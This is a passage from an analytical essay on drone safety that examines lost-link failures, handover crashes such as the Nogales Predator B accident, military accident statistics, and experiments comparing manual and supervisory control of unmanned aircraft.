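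Many preset responses also depend on satellite navigation, and a jammer that blocks the control link may block GPS as well. Without a position fix, a small drone cannot fly home or hover over a fixed point. It can keep itself level and descend, but the wind will carry it. A drone that descends from 30 metres at 2 metres per second in a wind of 5 metres per second could land up to 75 metres from where it started. If the drone has cameras or other sensors, they can replace GPS for a while.

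Some failures disable the link and the automation together. In March 2015, a short circuit drained a Predator's batteries, and the U.S. Air Force concluded that without electrical power the aircraft could neither maintain its satellite link nor fly its lost-link route. That June, leaking fuel caught fire on another Predator and damaged its link, its flight controls and eventually its engine, the Air Force reported. In January 2016, a memory fault on a third Predator made the flight computer reset and broke the link. The aircraft then began "a corrupted emergency mission", Air Force Times (2017) reported, and crashed in Iraq.

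A fourth Predator lost its link over south-eastern Turkey in August 2017 and crashed without attempting its emergency mission, according to C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017*. Two weeks later, a fifth lost its satellite link 16 hours into a mission. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reported that the Air Force never found out why the link was lost or where the aircraft went.

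These crashes limit the central argument, because a supervised aircraft stays under control after losing its link only if the onboard autopilot survives whatever broke the link. Giving the link and the autopilot separate power supplies and computers would help, though little would help in a fire.

### Changing stations in flight

Crews also hand control from one station to another on purpose. Military drones often have one crew near the runway for takeoff and landing, and another far away that flies the rest of the mission by satellite. Each handover exposes the aircraft to the same hazard as a reconnection, because the new station's settings take effect immediately.

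On 24 November 2015, an MQ-9's generator failed, and its crew diverted it to a nearer base. A different launch and recovery crew there took control at about 14,000 feet to land it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, they had not calibrated their station for the MQ-9, and the aircraft immediately went into reverse thrust, which is normally used to slow down on the ground. It stalled and fell about 8,000 feet in less than a minute.

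The new crew asked the original crew to take the aircraft back, which regained control by satellite just above 6,000 feet. All three flight control assemblies had failed during the fall and the aircraft could no longer be landed, so the instructor pilot deliberately crashed it in an unpopulated area. Although the battery had held enough charge for a normal landing, the divert was a reasonable precaution that went wrong at the handover.

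The U.S. Air Force found that a misconfigured throttle had also put an MQ-9 into reverse thrust in an earlier crash, in Nevada in December 2012. In that crash, the fault appeared when the pilot switched off the autopilot's altitude hold with the throttle lever pulled back from full power. In June 2016, another MQ-9 stalled and crashed while its pilot was busy with the handover checklist and missed the stall warnings, according to the Air Force.

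A station that sent only commands such as "hold" or "land" would have no throttle to calibrate, but it would still need the right data for the aircraft type. A wrong altitude reference or an old map could do as much harm as a badly set throttle. With either kind of station, the aircraft could compare the new settings with its current state before accepting the handover. For example, a simple check would let it reject a reverse-thrust setting while flying at 14,000 feet.

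Keeping the old link open during a handover lets the crew return to it if the new one fails, as the November 2015 crew discovered too late. In May 2017, an MQ-9 crew switched off a modem before landing, which cut the aircraft's link to the distant mission crew. The U.S. Air Force reported that the station then lost the downlink on final approach and the aircraft was destroyed.

### How often links fail, and what the rules require

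Accident reports give an impression of how often links fail, but no useful rate. The investigators of the March 2016 crash said downlink loss was so common that they did not count it as a significant factor, and the Kanoya crew had link trouble daily, but neither report gives the number of events per flight hour. Accident reports also don't count the drones that lost their link and returned safely, so a crash alone doesn't show how well a fleet's fallback works. One crash in 1,000 lost links would mean the fallback is very good, while one in ten would be alarming.

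Under the FAA's 2016 notice, a lost-link procedure in the United States should include a route, points at which to circle, altitudes, communication arrangements, and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. The details differ between aircraft and appear in each operation's certificate. The notice also reserved transponder code 7400 for lost links, although some aircraft, such as the Global Hawk, continued to use 7600, the code for a crewed aircraft with a failed radio. The notice expired in 2017, but the *Beacon/ADS-B Systems* section of the FAA's controller manual gives the same steps for code 7400.

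The standards body RTCA published more detailed guidance, DO-400, in 2023. It covers every phase of a flight and sets out actions for the aircraft, the pilot and the controllers. An arriving drone should continue to the last point controllers have cleared it to, complete any standard arrival route it has joined, and then fly the published approach in its flight plan and land. DO-400 does not become official guidance unless the FAA adopts it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*.

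European rules are less settled for large drones than for small ones. For most classes of small drone, EU product rules from 2019 require a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to others. The United Kingdom has adopted code 7400 for a lost link, but ICAO has not yet recognised it, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*. In 2025 the EU's aviation regulator added a new code to its rules of the air for radio failure in crewed aircraft, but none for drones. A large drone that lost its link on a flight from England to France could therefore send a code that British controllers expect but French controllers do not.

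## What the accident record shows

Crashes after a lost link make up only part of the accident record. A proper comparison of hand-flying with supervision would need the number of accidents per flight, or per landing, under each method. The US military has the longest records of drone accidents, but its published figures usually sort them by aircraft type, severity and cause, and seldom show how the crew was controlling the aircraft. Researchers have therefore compared types of drone, because some leave much more of the flying to the crew than others.

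### Five drones and their accidents

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) covers 74 Army, 239 Navy and 15 Air Force accidents between 1986 and 2004, involving five types of US military drone. Williams put each accident under one or more broad headings: human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure or unknown. He then sorted the human-factors accidents by issue, such as a poor display, an ineffective alarm or a skipped procedure, so "human factors" includes bad design as well as crew mistakes.

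| Drone | How the crew controlled it | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure | Main human-factors issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | By hand for takeoff and landing, in sight of the aircraft; knobs in between | 32 | 47% | 50% | Landing errors |
| Pioneer | By hand for landing, in sight of the aircraft; waypoints, knobs or joystick in between | 239 | 28% | 65% | Landing errors |
| Shadow | Launcher and automatic landing; menus in between | 24 | 21% | 67% | None stood out |
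| Predator | Joystick, pedals and a forward camera | 12 | 67% | 42% | Procedural errors |
| Global Hawk | A stored plan from takeoff to landing | 3 | 33% | 33% | Mission planning |

(Williams gives no total for the Predator, but 8 human-factors accidents at 67 per cent implies 12.)

The drones that landed themselves had fairly low shares of accidents attributed to human factors, and the Predator, which its pilots landed with a joystick, had the highest. This is weaker evidence for automation than it appears, because the percentages are hard to compare. The Air Force list covers only Class A mishaps, while the Army and Navy lists include less serious ones. Many entries were a single sentence long, so Williams relied partly on his own judgement to classify accidents. Reclassifying one Global Hawk accident would change that drone's share by 33 percentage points.

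The human-factors share also depends on how often the machinery breaks. Suppose two drones each have 5 crew-error accidents per 100,000 flight hours, but one also has 5 mechanical accidents and the other has 20. Crew error would cause 50 per cent of the first drone's accidents and 20 per cent of the second's. The Shadow's low share could partly reflect how often its equipment failed.

Only one of the eight Predator accidents attributed to human factors involved a landing error, so poor manual flying was not a common cause. Six involved procedural errors. In one of these, a crew carried out a handover checklist in the wrong order and switched off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. In another, a pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's memory in flight. Williams also cites a report that the key sequence for controlling the Predator's lights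 was almost the same as the one for cutting its engine.

The more automated drones had similar problems. A software bug put a taxi speed of 155 knots into a Global Hawk's mission plan, and the crew, unaware of it, told the aircraft to taxi after landing. It accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway. Fire Scout, a robotic helicopter that Williams treated separately, was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas made its altimeter read 2 feet. After a "land" command, it descended 2 feet, registered a landing and shut down its engine.

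A Shadow crew lost two aircraft in one mission. After the first had a landing accident, the crew sent a command to stop its engine, but its damaged antenna never received it. The station's software kept the command pending because the aircraft had not acknowledged it. When the crew took control of a second Shadow that was approaching to land, the station sent that aircraft the command to stop its engine.

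All of these commands were discrete, but the aircraft did not check them adequately. A simple limit would have rejected the taxi speed, and comparing the altimeter with another source of height would probably have saved the Fire Scout. An expiry time, or an address that named one aircraft, would have protected the second Shadow. These accidents support putting limits on commands and show that replacing a control stick with a menu achieves little without them.

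Estimates of the human contribution to accidents vary widely, even for the same type of drone. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, summarise several later studies. One found human factors in 79 per cent of 42 Air Force drone mishaps, most of them involving Predators. Another found crew failures in 50.5 per cent of 95 Predator mishaps and near misses. A third found human error in 42 per cent of 52 Class A mishaps involving Predators and Reapers. The studies used different definitions and covered accidents of different severity, so the falling percentages do not show that crews improved.

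A Predator crash in Afghanistan in March 2013 shows how loose these categories can be. A weather technician advised the crew to leave the area by 10:00 because a storm was approaching. A nearby base expected an attack, so the crew and the technician agreed that the aircraft could stay up to 30 minutes longer. It left at 10:28, entered cloud at 10:35 and lost its link at 10:39, after what investigators concluded was a lightning strike. The investigators found no evidence that human factors had contributed to the crash. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew might have decided differently if they had been on board.

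### The engine lever at Nogales

The best-documented procedural accident happened near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B to watch the border at night, and a pilot from the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other.

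Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If the pilot moved to the camera operator's console without first moving the lever, the engine would stop getting fuel.

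The console used to fly the aircraft could not establish a link before takeoff. A technician swapped the main processor cards between that console and the camera console, and the aircraft took off nearly two hours late. The pilot began his second shift at 3:00 a.m. Soon afterwards, one of his screens went blank, then came back with frozen data, and he decided to fly from the camera console instead.

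The checklist for switching consoles required a pilot at each console and required the pilot to match the new console's controls to the old one's. The Border Patrol agent had left the station, and the technician, who should have acted as co-pilot, did not. The pilot skipped the checklist because he was in a hurry. When he switched consoles, the new console's lever was in the middle position, and the engine stopped.

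The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He and the technician shut off the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow its lost-link route. This would have been a sensible response to a different problem, but the aircraft had no engine power and could not climb. It soon sank too low for the station's radio to reach it.

The backups also failed. To save its battery, the aircraft began switching off equipment, including its satellite link. The automatic ignition system needed that link, and the engine could not have restarted anyway with the lever set to cut off fuel. An instructor reached the station and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but could not regain contact in time. The aircraft hit the ground about 10 nautical miles from Nogales airport. Nobody was hurt.

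The pilot had 519 hours on the original Predator but only 27 on the Predator B. The original Predator's console had no equivalent of the Predator B's condition lever. His training records showed no instruction in changing consoles, and he was allowed to fly only with an instructor in the station. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. It lists repeated console failures, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight as contributing factors.

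Williams had already reported in December 2004 that a Coast Guard test of another drone, the Altair, had gone wrong in almost the same way. The engine died when the second station took control with a fuel switch out of position, but the Altair was high enough for its crew to restart the engine.

In the Nogales accident, the autopilot's altitude, airspeed and heading modes were on before the crew cut the link, according to the NTSB. The pilot was therefore not flying by hand in the usual sense, although people often have this kind of accident in mind when they blame remote piloting. As in the other handover accidents, the new console's settings took effect at once. An operator choosing commands from a menu would have had to select "shut down engine" deliberately, and the aircraft could have rejected that command in flight. The handover check that would catch a reverse-thrust setting could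 also reject a fuel-off setting.

### Landings by hand and by computer

Hand-flying should be most error-prone during landing, when the aircraft is close to the ground and the pilot has little time to correct a mistake. Williams found that landing errors contributed to 7 of 32 Hunter accidents (22 per cent) and 46 of 239 Pioneer accidents (19 per cent). The pilots stood within sight of the aircraft, so video delay did not cause these errors. Part of the difficulty was that left and right were reversed for the pilot when the aircraft flew towards them.

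The Shadow avoided those errors by landing automatically, but failures of its landing system contributed to 6 of its 24 accidents (25 per cent). Nobody can tell which method was safer without knowing how many landings each drone made. If the Shadow made 10,000 landings and the Hunter 5,000, the Shadow's landing system failed 0.6 times per thousand landings and the Hunter's pilots erred 1.4 times. If those numbers of landings were reversed, the Shadow would have the worse record, with 1.2 failures per thousand landings against 0.7 errors for the Hunter.

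Automatic landing became a public dispute in 2009, when John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for having pilots land its Predators when the Army left landings to software. According to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, figures from the Office of the Secretary of Defense showed that the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in Class A mishaps, with 36 per cent of the losses attributed to human error. Fifteen per cent of the accidents happened during landing.

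Those percentages imply about 23 aircraft lost to human error and about 10 lost in landing. A perfect automatic landing system would have saved at most about 10 of the 65, and fewer if some of those landings failed for mechanical reasons. Most of the losses happened in other phases of flight.

Guy Walsh, the Air Force general in charge of the Predators at Kandahar, said they were hard to land for reasons besides remote control. By the end of a mission the aircraft had burned most of its fuel, so it was very light and strong crosswinds pushed it about. Crews in Afghanistan often had no other runway nearby that faced into the wind.

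The Army's system used a ground radar to track the aircraft and sent it corrections to speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the aircraft too far off its approach path, the system sent it around for another attempt. An executive at AAI, which made the Shadow's ground station, told Route Fifty that the system had flown more than 100,000 missions and that he could remember very few landing incidents it had caused. That would be a large improvement on the early accident record in Williams's review, but a manufacturer's recollection is weak evidence.

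The Army's later figures show a worse record for its drones, although they don't isolate landings. Koch (2021) reports in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, an article from the Army's safety centre, that the Shadow's rate of Class B and C mishaps, which are less serious than Class A, nearly doubled between fiscal years 2017 and 2021. Human error accounted for 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps in the last three of those years, up from 17 per cent in the previous three. Over five years, it accounted for an average of 41 per cent of mishaps involving the Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator that also lands itself.

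Drones with automatic landing had about the same share of human-error accidents as the hand-landed Predator, although the Army's figures include less serious accidents. Most of the errors Koch describes happened before or at takeoff. One crew forgot to load terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another ignored an ice warning. A third entered the wrong lost-link settings and left an antenna pointing the wrong way, and their aircraft ran out of fuel. A fourth launched in the wrong flight mode, and the aircraft immediately pitched down.

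Some of these were errors in information the automation needed, and the aircraft could have blocked the launch until that information was in place. Shadow crews may also have been out of practice, because the fleet's annual flight hours fell from about 77,000 to 31,000. Koch blames poor supervision and failure to follow standards.

Cummings has said that drones had 16 times the accident rate of fighter jets when pilots took off and landed them over delayed links. Her figure is plausible for such a difficult task, but it can't be confirmed from the available Air Force rates, which count accidents per flight hour and do not separate delayed landings from others. By 2009 local crews were taking off and landing many of the Air Force's Predators, so a rate for the whole fleet mostly reflects other conditions.

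### New aircraft and old ones

Early comparisons with crewed aircraft made drones look very dangerous. Jaussi and Hoffmann quote one covering the five years to fiscal 2005, in which the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. They object that the Predator was new. Its fleet had flown about 141,000 hours by then, while the A-10 fleet had flown more than 4 million.

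New aircraft crash more often because engineers have not yet found all the faults and crews are still learning. The Predator's start was especially rushed because the Air Force acquired it from a technology demonstration programme, which left little time to develop its control station, manuals and training.

The accident rate of the larger MQ-9 Reaper fell quickly. US Air Force Safety Center figures, which Jaussi and Hoffmann reproduce, show 4 Class A mishaps in about 25,000 hours in fiscal 2009, or 15.8 per 100,000. At that rate, the fleet would have had about nine mishaps in fiscal 2010, but it had only one. From then until 2017 the annual rate ranged from 1.4 to 5.0.

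Comparing aircraft types at the same age is fairer. The next table gives each type's total Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, from the start of its record to the stated number of flight hours.

| Aircraft | At 100,000 hours | At about 506,000 hours | At about 1.14 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| F-16 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| F-15 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| A-10 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
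| U-2 | 13.3 | 6.1 | Not reached by 2017 |
| B-1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | Not reached by 2017 |
| F-22 | 6.4 | Not reached by 2017 | Not reached by 2017 |

Jaussi and Hoffmann found that only the F-16 differed significantly from the MQ-9, and it was worse. Their statistical test is questionable because they used a chi-square test, which normally compares counts, on rates that overlap because each one includes all earlier mishaps. The result also depends on the unit. The B-1's score was 9.42, just below the significance threshold of 9.49, but expressing the same five rates per 150,000 hours would raise it to about 14. Jaussi and Hoffmann acknowledge that this use of the test is unusual and treat its results as descriptive.

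The MQ-9 and the F-22, one of the most advanced crewed fighters, have had nearly identical rates of Class A mishaps. The MQ-9 had 17 in about 313,000 hours by the end of fiscal 2012, and the F-22 had 15 in about 289,000 hours by the end of 2017. Both aircraft passed 100,000 hours at about the same time, so the similarity does not come from comparing a modern drone with an old jet.

This objection seriously weakens the argument that early drones crashed because pilots flew them remotely, but it does not show that remote control adds no risk. Fighters turn hard and fly low, while a Reaper spends most of its time cruising, so one might expect the Reaper to have fewer mishaps. Class A mishaps also include some in which the aircraft survives but needs expensive repairs, and a fighter's repairs probably reach the cost threshold more easily. Jaussi and Hoffmann also compared remote pilots with pilots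 on board, rather than direct remote control with bounded commands.

Official comparisons can also favor drones. In *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, an Air Force article with data up to 2014, Stanley gives a combined rate of 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. He compares this with more than 12 accidents per 100,000 hours in general aviation, which covers all non-commercial flying. But civilian accident figures also include seriously damaged aircraft that flew again.

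Stanley also gives an early peak of 3.68 for the F-16, but the Safety Center's figures imply a rate of 15.8 for 1982 alone. The two numbers may measure different things, but the lower one makes the F-16 look much safer in its early years than it was. Stanley's rate of 1.93 for the MQ-9 matches the Safety Center's figure for fiscal 2013.

### Sorting crashes by control mode

Individual accident reports give more detail about who or what was flying. Three Reaper losses show how differently such accidents can begin.

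In Kuwait on 24 September 2020, a Reaper had landed and was slowing when another crew tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the first aircraft lost its uplink and began an uncontrolled left turn. Its built-in lost-link response then commanded full power and another takeoff, and the aircraft ran off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

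At Kanoya in 2023, the pilot was landing an MQ-9 by hand when the link failed. The aircraft began an automatic go-around, but the link returned and interrupted it. The pilot had about 1,537 flight hours on the MQ-9 and was qualified to instruct, so inexperience is not a good explanation. The U.S. Air Force found that a damaged antenna cable, which technicians had fitted ten days earlier, had forced the crew to use an antenna setup poorly suited to landing. The ground transmitter was also misaligned.

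The Reaper lost in the Middle East on 31 August 2025 was on its first flight after an engine change and had flown normally for 19 hours when its engine lost power. According to the U.S. Air Force, the cause was a chafed wire inside the unit that regulates the engine's fuel. Two automatic restarts failed, as did two manual attempts by the crew in South Dakota. Task & Purpose reported that the pilot glided the aircraft for nearly 10 minutes to a forced landing, which buckled its landing gear. US forces then destroyed the $23.6 million aircraft on the ground.

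| Accident | Control when the trouble began | Control at the end | Main cause | Could bounded commands have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 2020 | Landing roll, with commands by radio | Automatic lost-link response | Two crews on one frequency | Perhaps, if an onboard system had kept the aircraft on the runway |
| Kanoya, 2023 | Manual landing | Manual, after an automatic go-around | Lost uplink and a throttle lever at idle | Probably |
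| Middle East, 2025 | Return flight under a distant crew | Forced landing guided by the crew | Chafed wire in the fuel control unit | No |

Mechanical losses like the last one are common. In June 2020 a Reaper over Africa developed a severe fuel leak, and its crew crashed it on purpose, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020*. That October, another lost its engine after an oil leak in Afghanistan. Air Combat Command reported that the crew picked an improvised landing site but hit a ridge while trying to avoid what might have been a building. Neither direct remote control nor bounded commands would have kept those engines running. With either method, a person's judgement about where to come down may still protect people on the ground.

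Other crashes fit no single category. In June 2018, a Reaper had a mechanical fault, an oil leak, but the crew's handling caused the crash. The crew departed from the preferred procedure for landing with little or no engine power. The U.S. Air Force found that the pilot used the flaps to slow the aircraft, and it stalled just short of the runway.

The June 2016 accident, in which a Reaper stalled during a handover, is even harder to classify. According to Jaussi and Hoffmann, the new crew unknowingly switched on a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet while the aircraft was at 8,500, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot mistook the climb for a malfunction and used a command that turned off every autopilot mode and the automatic stall protection. He then reduced power without lowering the nose enough. An analyst could count this as a manual-control accident, because the pilot was flying when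 the aircraft stalled, or as an automation accident, because a misunderstood autopilot setting led him to take over. It also illustrates why limits should stay on when the pilot takes the controls.

Hand-flown landings, skipped checklists and mismatched levers have destroyed aircraft, and onboard checks could have prevented some of those losses. The accident record cannot show how much safer supervision is overall than direct remote control, because it lacks counts of safe flights in each mode and the services changed their aircraft, crews, links and missions along with their control methods.

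Better record-keeping alone would not settle the matter quickly. A mature fleet with 2 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, 15 per cent of them in landing, would have 0.3 landing mishaps per 100,000 hours. If automatic landing halved that rate, a study would need about 70 landing mishaps to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would take about 16 million flight hours in each mode, or more than a century of Reaper flying at the 2017 pace. Hard landings and aborted approaches happen much more often, so counting those would give an answer sooner.

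## What experiments comparing control modes found

An experiment can change only the controls while keeping the drone and task the same, which avoids comparing different aircraft, such as the Predator and the Shadow. A direct test of the case for bounded commands would also vary the delay on the link and count crashes, losses of control and close approaches to other aircraft. Each experiment described here does part of this. Several measured speed, accuracy or workload, which affect safety only indirectly, and most used simulators, beginners or both.

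### A drone in a damaged reactor

The comparison closest to the claim comes from Duke University, where Cummings worked at the time. *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, compared a supervisory interface with what they call "enhanced teleoperation". Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a plan to recruit 36 adults from the university, with no flying experience required. Each participant would fly a drone through a building standing in for an earthquake-damaged nuclear plant, read the reactor's status from a control panel, and bring the drone back. After the participant read the panel, the researchers would play the sound of an explosion and change the building so that the drone could not leave the way it came in.

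The participants used a tablet and formed three groups.

| Training | Modules completed | Controls in the test | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joysticks only | All six | Joysticks | $40 |
| Both | All six, for both interfaces | Waypoints on a map | $50 |
| Waypoints only | Four, without navigation or emergency handling | Waypoints on a map | $25 |

The payments reflected how long each course took. The researchers planned to record the time to reach the panel, the accuracy of the reading, the time to return, and any crash that prevented a safe return.

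The supervisory interface tended to produce more successful missions, but the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment this small could also fail to detect a real benefit. If 12 people flew with joysticks and 24 with waypoints, and the true success rates were 50 and 75 per cent, the experiment would have only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would require nearly 60 people on each interface.

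The two screens also differed in layout. According to Duke University's *Interface Overview*, the joystick screen showed the camera picture with a map in one corner, and the operator could swap the two. The supervisory screen gave most of its space to the map. A large map might help people find their way around a building whichever controls they use, so even a significant result would not have shown that waypoints were responsible. The word "enhanced" also suggests that the joystick drone had some automatic help, which would make the comparison a fairly demanding test of supervision.

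The researchers had expected people trained on both interfaces to do as well as the waypoint-only group in normal conditions and better after the explosion. *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* (Kim, 2018), a Duke master's thesis on an experiment with the same three groups, reports that the waypoint-only group outperformed the joystick group, while the group with both kinds of training did unexpectedly poorly. Kim concludes that extra training can damage skills a person already has.

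Zhou and colleagues examined this further with hidden Markov models, which infer an operator's changing strategy from the sequence of actions. They found that people with both kinds of training were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than people who had learned only the supervisory interface, perhaps because they sometimes acted as if they still had joysticks. Kim reports a clear advantage for the waypoint-only group, while Zhou and colleagues found no significant advantage for the supervisory interface. The poor results of people with both kinds of training may also explain this difference, if Zhou and colleagues' comparison combined both groups that used the supervisory interface.

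The result matters for training but provides little evidence about whether joysticks are useful as a backup. The people who had learned both methods had only waypoints in the test, so nobody could switch to joysticks when the building changed.

In the talk that the National Academies summarised in 2018, Cummings described a "recent limited experiment" that may well have been this one. Supervisory control helped in normal circumstances. After a simulated accident it could slow things down, though it did no worse than manual control. The need to explore may explain the slowdown. Waypoints are quick to place when the map is right, but after the explosion the operator had to find out which passages were still open before placing any.

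Participants also had an unusual incentive to hurry, because the researchers offered a $100 gift certificate for the fastest trip in and out of the building with a correct reading. Crash results might differ among operators whose employers cared more about avoiding damage to the drone.

### Changing a route and following one

The clearest result in favour of manual control comes from a NASA simulation of large drones in airspace shared with crewed aircraft. In *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, Fern, Rorie and Shively report how quickly drone pilots complied with air traffic control instructions with each of three interfaces. In waypoint mode, the pilot edited the planned route. In autopilot mode, the pilot entered a heading, speed or altitude for the aircraft to hold. In manual mode, the pilot used a throttle and stick.

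| Measure | Waypoint | Autopilot | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start responding at the controls | 6 s | 1 s | 4 s |
| Time to enter the change | 33 s | 9 s | 1 s |
| Total time to comply | 54 s | 31 s | 27 s |

Manual and autopilot modes were significantly faster overall than waypoint mode. A drone flying at 160 knots would travel about 1.9 kilometres further before complying in waypoint mode than in autopilot mode. The gap between autopilot and manual modes would be about 330 metres, and Fern and colleagues do not report that difference as significant.

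Manual control was by far the quickest way to enter a change, because a pilot can turn the aircraft just by moving the stick. Pilots in autopilot mode made up some of that time by starting to respond sooner. Waypoint mode took longer because pilots had to edit the route, though part of the extra time may be due to the particular software used. Fern and colleagues warn that a poorly designed interface can slow pilots down considerably.

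Like a waypoint, a command such as "fly heading 270" is a bounded command, so the experiment did not simply compare hand-flying with supervision. The result therefore counts against using waypoints for urgent changes, as Williams had expected when he surveyed the control stations in 2007, but it does not show much of a penalty for commanding a heading or an altitude.

It also measured how quickly pilots complied with instructions and did not count collisions or near misses. Fern and colleagues argue that these times indicate how fast pilots would respond to a collision warning. That is plausible for the time spent operating the controls, but a pilot facing a collision warning may first have to work out which way to turn, which a controller's instruction already specifies.

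Waypoints look much better when the aircraft has to follow a preset route. Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, tested this for the FAA with 32 people who had never operated an unmanned aircraft system. Half were pilots of crewed aircraft with 73 to 3,000 flight hours, and the rest had no flight experience. They supervised a simulated Cessna along a 60-mile route for about 40 minutes. In the automatic condition, the aircraft flew from waypoint to waypoint by itself. In the condition Williams calls manual, the participant clicked buttons to change the heading and altitude.

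Nobody used the station's joystick, so both conditions were forms of supervisory control. The experiment compared two command levels, and its "manual" results are not results for hand-flying.

The aircraft began the first leg pointing about 3 degrees left of its course and would miss the next waypoint by 0.8 miles if the participant did nothing. The automatic mode and every pilot corrected the heading, but several participants without flight experience did not correct it. Automatic flight was significantly more accurate on this leg (F(1,24) = 29.24, p < 0.001), mainly because of the beginners' errors.

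On the second leg, the pilots who set their own headings stayed closer to the route than the automatic mode did. The software turned the aircraft when it came within 0.8 miles of a waypoint, a simple rule that suited this turn badly. Automation made no significant difference overall on this leg, but its effect depended on who was flying (p = 0.036). An onboard controller's performance depends on the rule it follows, and a trained person using a more direct command can outperform a controller with a crude rule.

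Williams also varied whether participants could hear engine noise and alarms, so each combination of control mode, experience and sound had only four people.

### Noticing failures and other aircraft

Williams also measured how participants responded to failures, which bears more directly on safety. Four times during the flight, either the engine or the heading control failed, and the participant had to press a "recovery" button. He expected people in the automatic condition to become complacent and respond more slowly, but the control mode had no significant effect on responses to engine failures. Sound did have a clear effect. A quarter of the participants without sound failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, compared with none of those who had it.

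This result is mildly reassuring about supervision, but the test was easy. Participants knew that failures might occur, the flight was short, and pressing one button solved the problem. The test measured whether they noticed a failure, but not whether they could have dealt with it by flying the aircraft.

Experience sometimes let pilots detect a failure before the alarm. When the heading control failed, the aircraft drifted 10 degrees off heading before the warning appeared. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed the button before the warning, but none of the pilots with sound did. Some pilots in both groups had evidently noticed the drift but waited for the warning with the cursor already over the button.

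Participants also had to call out aircraft that came within 5 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Only two people missed one, and performance did not differ significantly between control modes. One of the two, a pilot, had zoomed the map in to a range of 1 mile while trying to fly as close to the route as possible, so the other aircraft was off the screen. Pilots who set their own headings zoomed in more than anyone else. One missed aircraft is weak evidence, but it illustrates how precise steering might take attention away from everything else.

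People in the automatic condition reported less time pressure, both in flying the aircraft (p = 0.016) and in responding to failures (p = 0.024). However, neither a lower workload nor a greater sense of awareness necessarily means fewer accidents. In another simulation from the NASA project, a traffic display raised pilots' ratings of their awareness without changing how close they came to other aircraft.

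### Real delivery flights

Flights outside the laboratory should give better evidence because the wind and the consequences of a mistake are real. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports on 19 flights of a medical delivery drone in upstate New York, all flown by two certified pilots. The study treats the 16 flights in which the drone stayed within the pilot's sight as low autonomy and the three in which it went out of sight as high autonomy.

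The study links higher autonomy to better drone performance. On the three longer flights, the drone with higher autonomy covered 20.6 per cent more distance per unit of flight time, used 9 per cent less power, and had 71 per cent less "waypoint deviation". These figures are hard to interpret because the study also reports a 22 per cent lower speed for the high-autonomy flights, although distance divided by time is average speed. The contradiction probably arises because the study divided its measures, including speed, by flight time. If two drones flew at 20 metres per second, one for 10 minutes and the other for 20, the second would score half as much for speed.

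The study measured deviation as the spread in the drone's direction of travel, which counts intended turns as deviation. The flights in sight of the pilot followed large loops, while the others were straight, so a drone on a looped flight would score poorly even if it followed the route perfectly. The drones on the longer flights also faced lighter headwinds.

The study found little difference for the operators. Two qualified drone pilots observed the flights and rated how well each operator kept track of the flight path and altitude. Average ratings for following the flight path were 5.4 per cent lower on the high-autonomy flights, although a slightly larger share of those flights received the top rating. Ratings of situation awareness were slightly higher. The study concludes that its data do not support its hypotheses that autonomy improves operators' performance or awareness.

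One group had only three flights, so the study was very unlikely to reach the opposite conclusion. It did no significance tests and estimated its statistical power at 8 to 61 per cent, depending on the measure. Distance, route shape and autonomy all changed together, so even several hundred such flights would not separate the effect of the control mode from that of the route. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* is most useful for showing that researchers can collect this kind of data during routine deliveries.

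### Deciding when to take over

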